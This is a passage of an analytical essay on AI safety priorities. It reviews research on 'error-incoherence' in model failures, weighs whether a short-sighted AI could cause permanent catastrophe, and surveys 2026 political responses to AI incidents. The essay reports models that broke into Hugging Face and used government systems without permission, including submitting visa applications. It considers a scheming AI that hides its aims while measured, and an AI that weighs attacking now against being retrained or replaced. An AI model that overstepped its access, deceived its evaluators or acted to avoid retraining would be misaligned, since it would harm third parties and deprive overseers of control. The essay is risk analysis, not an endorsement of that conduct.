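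This is weak evidence about AI. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that the six people who judged coherence disagreed sharply with one another. They may also have been judging simplicity rather than coherence, since a simple system such as a thermostat has few ways to behave inconsistently. The list of institutions is also a problem, because if an institution can become well known by being either clever or well organised, a list of well-known ones will include few that are neither, and the two qualities will look opposed even if they are unrelated.

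Even if the theory is right, it offers limited comfort. The US Congress was among the least coherent institutions in the survey, but *Notes* argues that it would still gather resources and influence effectively if it had the power to achieve almost anything it wanted. People have wiped out many species without having consistent aims, yet the reassuring conclusion seems to assume that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it plans more coherently. A commenter on the post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* spelled out this assumption.

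### Splitting error into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. (Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the team.) They gave models the same task many times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors cancel out on average.

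Suppose the target score is 1. One system scores 0.8 every time, so its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. Another scores 1 in 96% of runs and 0 in the other 4%. Its average score is 0.96, its squared bias is 0.0016 and its variance is 0.0384. Its total error is also 0.04, but its error-incoherence is 0.96. Which system is more dangerous depends on the task. If a score of 0 means a meltdown, for example, only the second system causes meltdowns, in 4% of its runs.

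The second system also illustrates a general rule that when every attempt either passes or fails, error-incoherence equals the success rate. If a fraction *p* of attempts pass, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance divided by the error is *p*. Across a set of tasks, the pooled figure can be lower than the average success rate, because tasks that a model always fails add error without adding variance, but it can't be higher. So a model can only have a high figure on pass-or-fail tasks if it usually succeeds.

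The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all released before autumn 2025. To compare model sizes, Hägele and colleagues added the open-weight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

| Task | How they measured error | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general academic knowledge), both multiple choice | Distance from the correct answer | 30 per question, with 10 different sets of worked examples |
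| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | Share of automated tests failed | 30 per problem |
| Questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected | Distance from the answer labelled as safe | 30 per question |
| Imitating a simple optimiser | Distance from the correct end point | 4,096 starting points |

A check with 100 attempts indicated that 30 were enough for stable averages across a whole set of questions, but not for reliable figures on single questions.

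### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on every task and for every leading model they tested. On the software problems, it also rose with the number of actions. Bias and variance were both higher on questions that drew longer reasoning, but variance grew faster. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

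The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups but higher error-incoherence on the hardest, because variance fell more slowly with size than bias did there. The pattern on GPQA was similar. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five MMLU groups and rose slightly in the hardest. For Llama 3, it did not rise even in the hardest group. When the team fitted reasoning length and model size together, reasoning length was the much stronger predictor.

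In the optimiser experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function in steps of fixed length. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Larger models followed the right path for longer, and bias shrank much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. However, this experiment measured variance between starting points, which is a different kind of inconsistency from the one measured in the other experiments. The models made no random choices, so a second run from the same point would have ended in the same place.

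#### Reasoning budgets and ensembling

Users can limit how much reasoning a model does. Raising this limit improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between attempts in which a model happened to reason at length and those in which it happened to reason briefly.

Ensembling (combining several attempts) helped more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. By that rule, averaging 32 runs of the system that fails 4% of the time would cut its variance from 0.0384 to 0.0012 and its total error from 0.04 to 0.0028. Its error-incoherence would fall from 0.96 to 0.43. Averaging would not help the system that always scores 0.8, because it has no variance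 to reduce.

This remedy works only if nothing irreversible happens before someone combines the results. People can combine 32 answers to a chemistry question, but if the first of 32 agents deletes a database, the other 31 decisions come too late to prevent it.

### Two meanings of one word

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objected that the team defined "incoherence" technically and then drew conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. A system can be highly incoherent in one sense and not at all in the other. An agent that repairs a database every morning and deletes the repair every afternoon is incoherent in the ordinary sense, but its error-incoherence is 0 because every run ends the same way. An agent that chose a different harmful plan in each run and carried it out skilfully could have an error-incoherence close to 1.

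A commenter on RobertM's post partly defended the measure. A system that picked a new goal at random would have to remember it to make progress. If it forgot, it might pick another the next day and end up flailing. High variance between runs is therefore some evidence that a system won't pursue a wrong goal for long. This defence is weaker for harm that an agent can do in a single session, where it has little time to forget.

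Variation can also be deliberate. Another commenter observed that the best strategy in many games is to act unpredictably, as a poker player does when bluffing. Error-incoherence doesn't distinguish this kind of strategic variation from mistakes.

A team member replied under RobertM's post that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They listed two other kinds of coherence that the team hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble one another. They also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligence.

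The team then revised the paper and the accompanying blog post. They changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper's abstract, although the abstract on the conference page for *The Hot Mess of AI* still has the old word. In the blog post, they changed the claim that variance dominates on complex tasks to a claim about long tasks, and described the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". They also replaced a warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a section on the limits of the method. They kept their example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. RobertM also made corrections, after a reader showed that RobertM's own post had misdescribed some of the paper's results.

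### Why better models can look less coherent

RobertM also described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be over 99%, even if it were capable enough to dominate humanity. A member of the team answered that people would be much better off with such a model than with one whose errors were mostly bias. If RobertM's model pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. This argument assumes that variation in a model's benchmark answers predicts variation in its goals, which the experiments didn't test.

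In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the team's data. They made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the team's code.

| Pattern of answers | Right answers | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Nearly always wrong in the same way | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
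| Slightly more often right than either wrong answer | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| Evenly spread | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score for incoherence, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets a low one. This happens because each attempt in the comparisons of model size was a single letter, and the code averaged the attempts with a geometric mean, which puts nearly all the weight on the most common letter. If that letter is correct, the bias almost disappears and the code counts any remaining error as variance. The Brier score, another measure that Hägele and colleagues used, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. It would give the first model an error-incoherence of 0.89 and the second 0.11.

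Over many questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 60 of 100 hard questions and is right 70% of the time on the rest. In one pass through the questions, it departs from its usual answer 12 times and is wrong 72 times, for an error-incoherence of 0.17. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only 10 questions and is right 90% of the time on the other 90. It departs from its usual answer 9 times and is wrong 19 times, for an error-incoherence of 0.47. The larger model is more consistent, but its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high.

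Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the three open-weight families:

- how widely the answers spread across the options;
- how often two attempts disagree;
- how often an attempt departs from the model's most common answer;
- how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right.

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. They were also lower on the full GPQA set and on its hardest fifth.

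These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. As models grow, they vary less from one attempt to the next, but on hard questions their consistent mistakes can decline even faster, so variation makes up more of the error that remains. Someone planning for accidents needs to know how many to expect, which can't be worked out from variation's share of the error. The number also depends on how much work people give to AI, so a model that makes mistakes half as often but does four times as much work will make twice as many.

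The dispute over how to summarise the size results depends partly on what counts as an experiment. A member of the team defended the paper by noting that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. These were Sohl-Dickstein's survey and the optimiser experiment, which used very small models. Results were mixed for the language models, which resemble future systems most closely.

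### Lack of ability and lack of aim

Bias, in the paper's sense, includes errors caused by ignorance. A model that has never learned a chemistry fact may give the same wrong answer 30 times, but this isn't evidence that it has a wrong goal. A larger model that has learned the fact has lower bias but the same aims. RobertM made this objection to the optimiser experiment, where the small models missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were aiming at a different target.

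A commenter replied that the experiment is still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it. RobertM's objection seems stronger, because the training data contained only one objective, so no model could learn a tempting wrong one. People who would put superintelligence first worry that a model will learn an aim that fits its training but leads it to act differently later.

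The measure would also struggle with a model that hides its aims. The team thinks a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true once it acts on its aims. Until then, it would give the right answers on tests apart from occasional slips, which would give it a high error-incoherence. RobertM pointed out that such a system would look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it.

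Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model traces a path through a huge space of possible states, and hardly any systems that could do this would steer towards a fixed goal. RobertM replied, borrowing an argument from Claude Opus 4.5, that hardly any would write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Companies are now working hard to train agents to stay on task for long periods. A member of the research team agreed that every useful property takes work, but argued that companies train models to make fewer errors and pay little attention to which kind remains. If so, the theory doesn't predict what share of the remaining errors will be incoherent.

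### Difficulty or length

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with length. One of RobertM's readers thought this made the result trivial, since harder tasks cause more blunders but not more malice, and blunders must therefore make up more of the error. But bias includes consistent mistakes as well as malice, and such mistakes also become more common on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues found that bias did increase, but less steeply than variance, which they couldn't have known in advance.

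They also controlled for difficulty directly. For each GPQA question, they split a model's attempts into longer and shorter halves at the median length. Both halves contained the same questions and had about the same accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found a similar result on the software problems when they split attempts by the number of actions.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the long attempts were at harder questions. The problem Graham and colleagues found with accuracy can't easily explain the result either, since accuracy hardly differed between the halves.

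However, the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short and plausible chain of reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options, while long chains can lead to any of them. The shorter half would then be more consistent for any model because of how the question is built. A model might also reason for longer on attempts where it has already become confused.

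The experiment with reasoning budgets favours these explanations. When Hägele and colleagues directly increased the amount of reasoning, most models became slightly less error-incoherent. They suggest that larger budgets help models to backtrack and correct mistakes. Long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom of trouble than a cause of it. It could still be a useful warning sign, because an operator could stop an agent that is taking much longer than usual and ask a person to look.

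### Other measures from 2026

Research on long tasks has found a different pattern, in which results vary most between runs at intermediate task lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length, with three runs at each length. On embodied tasks, the kind designed for robots, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, then 26%, then 7%. The standard deviation between runs rose from 6 percentage points to 17 and then 23, before falling back to 6 at the longest length. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate also fell as tasks got longer, and its results also varied most at the third length.

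At the longest length, GPT-5-mini failed so reliably that its error-incoherence, scored as pass or fail, could be no higher than about 0.07. By that measure, its failures had become highly consistent, but pass-or-fail scoring doesn't distinguish a run in which the agent dropped the object from one in which it never found it. An experimenter who wants to know whether an agent fails senselessly has to look at its actions as well as its score.

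*Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect an agent's success to vary most on tasks of intermediate length. If an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, the variance in its success is greatest when the number of steps is around one divided by that chance. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps would be least predictable at about 100 steps. It would nearly always succeed on much shorter tasks and nearly always fail on much longer ones. Real agents' mistakes tend to cluster, because a confused agent often stays confused, and according to the paper this should make variance rise higher and sooner. A more reliable agent would be least predictable on longer tasks, where companies are also likely to give it more responsibility.

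Some research measures coherence by whether a model's preferences stay consistent from one choice to the next. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models have more coherent values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making options better or worse in steps. A model that prefers one option to another should still prefer it after that option is improved. Across 16 models, an average of only 58% of the comparisons had no reversals between neighbouring steps. The best GPT-5.4 model, at 74%, was a "mini" version rather than the largest. Some small open-weight models scored about the same as far more capable ones.

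The reversals may be mostly small, since a curve that never falls still accounted for 93% of the variation on average. Ajayi and colleagues also warn that companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. In their results, preferences do not clearly become more or less coherent with scale.

Graham and colleagues studied models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI, and usually make them by training an ordinary model on one narrow bad habit. Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, choosing questions with a clear meaning and an answer that should matter. An AI judge grouped the answers by position, separating those that were incompatible. Ordinary leading models seldom contradicted themselves, but a version of GPT-4.1 trained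 to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Its answers were as varied as if it had held about 2.4 equally common positions on each question.

That model had also become worse at mathematics, so some of its inconsistency may have come from lost ability. But a model trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography kept its mathematical ability and was still inconsistent. It would answer "Hitler" when asked who it was, and was equally likely to give that answer when users asked who *they* were. In another pair of models, trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency. These models therefore seem to be incoherent because of their narrow training, which makes them poor evidence that misaligned AIs would generally be incoherent. Experiments on such models may also reveal little about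 an AI that steadily pursues a bad aim.

### What the paper recommends

In the abstract, Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make it relatively more important to research reward hacking and goal misspecification, which means training a model towards an objective that differs from what its designers wanted. Hägele and colleagues also suggest in the ethics statement that there should be more focus on preventing unpredictable accidents, "rather than solely defending against coherent malicious behavior".

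The abstract's advice comes from dividing bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers intended. Greater capability should reduce the first gap, along with variance, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the second.

Suppose a model has a variance of 0.04 and both parts of its bias are 0.1. Its squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. If a more capable model has a variance of 0.0004 and the first part of its bias is 0.01, but the flaw in the objective stays at 0.1, its squared bias is 0.11², or about 0.012, and its error-incoherence is about 0.03. If developers train a very capable system towards the wrong objective, its failures should therefore be highly consistent. Hägele and colleagues share this worry, but they didn't test it, because they believe none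 of their tasks had a seriously flawed objective.

Work on reward hacking is alignment work, and it matters for both mid-capability systems and superintelligence, so the abstract doesn't support moving money from alignment to robustness. The ethics statement comes closer, but the word "solely" means it only supports adding accident prevention to existing work. A funder might still conclude from the paper that research on hidden goals, which nobody trained into the model, deserves a smaller share of funding. That conclusion would depend on variation in test answers predicting how an AI will behave when it has a real chance to gain power.

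Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries that regulators will draw a broader conclusion, that organisations should prevent accidents instead of constraining misaligned goals. Kinne describes a third kind of failure, in which a model's answers stay consistent with one another while drifting away from reality. A medical model could pass the same checks every year as its advice became steadily worse. Kinne argues that splitting error into bias and variance can't detect this. In fact it would appear as bias if someone compared the model with up-to-date correct answers, but many organisations don't have such answers. (Kinne has an interest in the matter, as the founder of a venture that aims to detect this kind of drift.)

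How to reduce inconsistent failures depends on their cause, which error-incoherence doesn't reveal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information that would have revealed a danger, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post proposes a sequence of tests to separate these causes. The first test repeats the instruction just before the harmful step. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost track of the instruction. If it doesn't, the second test gives it an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would point to a fault in the model's values.

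The post predicts that the first cause is the most common and the third is the rarest, but reports no results. These tests would be more useful to a funder than another measurement of variance, because each outcome would call for a different remedy: better memory over long tasks, training to check before acting, or alignment research.

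## Whether a short-sighted AI could do permanent harm

An agent that loses track of an instruction could kill people before anyone noticed. But the first-stage risk, *p*₁, counts only disasters that humanity never recovers from, and a short-sighted AI would struggle to cause one. It may do its damage in an hour and then ignore the survivors, or stop working because nobody is left to run the power stations.

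### Four outcomes that need different abilities

How much planning a disaster takes depends on how it ends. An AI could kill everyone and itself without robots, according to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. It could also rule over people without robots, since people would do the work. An AI would need machines able to replace human labour only if it wanted to rule a world without people. The table also includes disasters that leave survivors.

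| Outcome | What has to happen | Does it take long-range planning? | Is it permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Very many people die, but enough people and institutions remain to rebuild | No | No |
| Collapse of civilisation | Survivors lose electricity, industry and working governments | No | Perhaps, depending on what they have left |
| Permanent disempowerment | Something keeps people from ever regaining control | Yes, by the AI or by people using it | Yes |
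| Extinction | Nobody survives, or the survivors die out | Not in principle, but it is hard to achieve without planning | Yes |

Mass death is the harm a short-sighted AI could most easily cause. If a disaster killed 90% of the world's 8 billion people and the population then grew by 1% a year, it would recover in about 230 years, or about 460 years if the disaster killed 99%.

A collapse of civilisation is harder to judge, because survivors would have to rebuild industries as well as their numbers. They might go without computer chips for generations, though people can live without them. AI needs chips to run, so a collapse would probably also stop the system that caused it. The collapse could still become permanent if the damage continued, for example through a lasting loss of farmland, or if a second disaster struck while the survivors were weak.

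Humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out. Suppose a disaster left 1,000 isolated communities, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all died out would be about 1 in 23,000. With only 100 communities, it would be 37%. The real chance could be much higher, because a single cause such as crop failure might threaten every community at once. An AI that planned ahead could also keep looking for survivors, while one that had lost power or moved on to another task would not.

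Permanent disempowerment is the least likely result of short-sightedness, because something has to keep people disempowered year after year. A dictator with an obedient AI might provide the long-term persistence that the AI lacks. A short-sighted AI could also contribute to permanent disempowerment indirectly, by weakening governments that would otherwise have stopped a company from building an unsafe superintelligence. In the two-stage calculation, that effect belongs in *q* or *p*₂, and a funder who also included it in *p*₁ would count it twice.

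### Why dependence on people might restrain an AI

AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone would probably doom itself, because data centres need so much human work to keep running. Power stations have many parts that break, and people make the replacements. According to AI Impacts, the chips that run AI last about five to seven years. New ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Engineers learned much of the necessary knowledge through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

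Better robots would solve only part of this problem, because the work takes skill as well as hands, and most people have only the hands. An AI might try to persuade or force skilled workers to help until it had learned from them. But it would need the cooperation of essential workers all over the world, which is harder to get than that of a small group it chose itself.

This dependence deters an AI only if the AI understands it, looks far enough ahead to see the consequences, and cares whether it keeps running. How far ahead it must look depends on what would fail. A power grid without staff might fail within days or weeks, so even an AI that cared only about the next few months would have a reason to keep people alive. Chips, however, take years to wear out. If an AI gives each year half the weight of the year before, everything after the sixth year makes up 1.6% of the total weight. The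 loss of the world's chip factories would hardly deter such an AI if it had its own power supply.

Neither loss would deter an agent that cared only about finishing a one-hour task. The prospect of loss can't prevent accidents either, because the AI never considers whether to cause a disaster. AI Impacts also points out that some people kill others and then themselves, so an agent may cause a disaster even if it foresees its own end.

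#### Rebuilding afterwards

One reply is that an AI wouldn't need to be self-sufficient before it attacked, only to expect that it could become so later. Stocks of fuel and spare parts would last much longer if people no longer used them. People make chips in ways that keep costs low, but an AI with plenty of time could use a simpler, slower method.

Whether this could work depends mainly on what the AI had at the start. With its own power supply and a few capable robots, it might rebuild slowly. If it relied on the public grid, it could lose power before it had repaired anything. A reader of the AI Impacts post thought it overstated the difficulties by overlooking partial solutions. The reader suggested considering what someone like the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do in advance to help an AI run without people, since people might give AIs that much influence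 within a decade or two.

Waiting is also risky for an AI. Suppose it believes that it would have a 40% chance of rebuilding if it attacked now, and would be certain to last if it first became self-sufficient. Each year of waiting brings a 20% chance that its developers retrain or replace it. If self-sufficiency is four years away, waiting is slightly better, because the AI has a 41% chance of getting that far. If it is five years away, the chance falls to 33% and attacking now looks better. (This assumes that the attack itself would be equally likely to succeed at either time.)

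The 40% in this example is only the AI's estimate of its chance of rebuilding. The true chance might be close to zero, in which case acting on its estimate would destroy both humanity and the AI. An AI's dependence on people is therefore a weak protection against overconfident systems, which may be the first to act.

#### Whether a dangerous AI would reason well

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI capable of killing everyone would make clumsy mistakes. titotal had already argued against a similar view in 2024, pointing to intelligent people with poor judgement, such as Isaac Newton, who spent much of his time on alchemy, and the Nobel-winning physicist Brian Josephson, who believed in psychokinesis. titotal also imagines copying into a computer the mind of a bricklayer who believes the Earth is flat. Many copies of him could transform the economy, but if they tried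 to conquer the world, their false beliefs and poor impulse control would probably make them fail.

These examples show that great ability in one field can go with foolishness in another, but not that a fool could defeat humanity, which would take competence in many fields at once. The claim that a dangerous AI must reason well is therefore convincing for takeover, less so for extinction, and weak for mass death. As titotal remarks, even a programmable calculator could kill billions if people were foolish enough to put it in charge of nuclear weapons.

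### Whether an early disaster would be a warning

If the first dangerous systems usually fail in their attacks, people might learn from those failures in time to stop a more capable system. titotal calls these failed attacks "warning shots" and expects several of them to build strong public support for AI safety measures, or even a total ban.

Warnings could come from human misuse of AI or from AI mistakes, as well as from hostile AI. Many more people would like to rob Fort Knox or seize a large company than to rule the world, and those aims are easier, so someone will probably use AI to achieve them first. titotal also doubts that the public would care whether a death came from malice or from a well-meaning system's mistake.

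titotal considers several reasons why the warnings might not come, or might not help:

- **AIs might cooperate and restrain the reckless ones.** titotal thinks that the irrational AIs would undermine trust among the rest, and that people might detect a conspiracy.
- **AIs might wait until they were almost certain to win.** Some might, but it would take only one that was willing to gamble.
- **Feeble attacks might make people complacent.** titotal thinks this could happen if there were only a few, but not if each attack was stronger than the last.
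- **AI might go from harmless to world-destroying too quickly for anyone to react.** titotal accepts that this would defeat the argument, but thinks such a rapid change is extremely unlikely.

A short-sighted AI that plots to do harm is likely to fail because it plans poorly. The argument is weaker for accidents, since the first serious one could itself be the disaster.

People might also respond to a warning in the wrong way. As titotal concedes, one country using AI to overthrow a neighbour's government could lead to an arms race.

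#### Whether prevention would remove the alarm

If small disasters lead to strong action, preventing them might leave people less prepared for a large one. A funder might worry that making today's agents more reliable would delay the laws needed to control a superintelligence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 1% chance of being permanent and a 10% chance of leading to laws that lower the later risk by 10 percentage points. Letting it happen would add one percentage point of risk and remove one, so the effects would cancel out, even without counting the deaths it caused. If the disaster also had a 5% chance of starting an arms race that raised the later risk by 10 points, letting it happen would increase the total risk.

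The ethical objection is that the victims would die for a political purpose they never agreed to. Their deaths would also be far more certain than the benefit.

There are also practical objections to knowingly letting an accident happen. Nobody can choose its size in advance, and safety researchers who let it happen would lose the public's trust, and with it much of their power to warn people about anything else.

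An AI system's operator can also prevent the harm and keep the warning. A monitor can stop an agent from damaging a system and record what the agent tried to do, and the operator can then publish the record. A funder who worries about losing the warning could therefore pay for prevention on condition that developers disclose near misses.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 partly test the warning argument, since the best-known ones did much less damage than the disasters titotal has in mind. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic later reported intrusions by its own models.

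#### Direct responses

In August, within weeks of the incidents, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking both companies for explanations and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Members of both parties also criticised the Trump administration for doing too little (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*).

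On 29 September, a public-interest group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. The breach dominated a Senate hearing the next day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. His call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

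The federal government responded most clearly on 9 October, when the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, ordered all AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. Anthropic had told officials that its models had used government and other systems without permission, including to submit 20 visa applications. The task force called its order "not optional" but named no penalty for not complying (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) also traces the task force's first action to the visa applications.

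At its first official meeting six days later, the task force began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on the risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders will build a system that companies can use to warn the government early about breaches.

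#### Washington in September

The alarm in Washington in September had a different immediate cause, a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the chance of that within a decade at over 10%. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who strongly favours racing China in AI, called for guardrails.

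Axios describes Washington as "already rattled" by the Hugging Face breach, so the breach may have made politicians more willing to listen. But one person's resignation drew a stronger reaction than the breach alone had, which is evidence that it doesn't take a disaster to cause alarm.

The alarm did not produce a law that month. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. The House had only four legislative days left before the election campaign, and no bill was close to passing, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone.

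The White House instead sought a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the year's safety failures, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) explains that it also responded to wider public fears about AI. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

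#### The Federal Trade Commission and other measures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, so it was probably not a response to the breach. A later CBS News report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, dates the start of the investigation to the summer.

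The incidents seem to have affected the FTC's requests. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency also planned to make executives testify. Its powers here cover unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so they are better suited to a case against a company that misled its customers about safety than to deciding whether anyone should build a more capable model.

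The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Such suspicion makes the companies' warnings less effective, even when they are accurate.

Several other measures had separate causes or unclear ones. California passed its law on advanced AI around November 2025, as Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026), so the incidents of 2026 can't have caused it. The federal government introduced a voluntary security review for new models in early August, soon after the Hugging Face disclosure, but the timing alone doesn't show that the disclosure prompted the review. OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did badly in safety tests. According to Amodei, no particular incident prompted Anthropic's later training delay either.

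#### How well the warnings worked

By early December, the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, so it addresses superintelligence as well as current agents. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it had one Republican sponsor.

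The incidents probably contributed to these bills, but Coxon's warning and the elections may have too. None of the three bills had become law. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the task force had given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and six companies had also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

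This record partly supports titotal's argument. Failures that did limited damage put AI safety on the political agenda within months, though they had not yet produced a federal law. The record also weakens the worry that preventing disasters would prevent alarm about AI, since disclosures and a resignation were enough to cause alarm.

Early failures are less useful as warnings, however, if a company takes months to notice them or its managers ignore the staff who do. One of the visa applications dated from May, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September and told the government in October. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

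### Findings that would change the first-stage risk

With *q* at 0.5 and *p*₂ at 99%, the two kinds of work counted equally when *p*₁ was about 2%. If the Delphi panel's 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities came entirely from mid-capability systems, about one in eleven of those catastrophes would have to be permanent for *p*₁ to reach that level. So most of the useful evidence would be about whether the harm is permanent, which a count of incidents can't measure.

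*p*₁ should fall if studies of recovery found that regions could feed themselves and restore basic electricity without outside help. It should rise if they found that most regions depended on the same few suppliers of fuel, fertiliser or spare parts, because one collapse could then leave every group of survivors without these supplies.

Evidence that AI could keep even a small data centre powered and repaired without people would also raise *p*₁, since the AI might outlast the collapse it had caused. Evidence that models greatly overestimate their ability to do this would raise it too. Researchers could test for overestimation by asking a model to predict its success at harmless repair tasks and then letting it try them. They should not ask for a full demonstration, because AI Impacts warns that asking an AI to show it can recreate itself would be dangerous.

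*p*₁ also depends on how governments respond to the next serious incident. It should fall if they impose enforceable limits before a more damaging failure occurs, and rise if they race one another. An early sign will come in mid-February 2027, when the task force's 120 days end and it becomes clear whether companies that conceal incidents will face any penalty.

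## Robustness and reliability work

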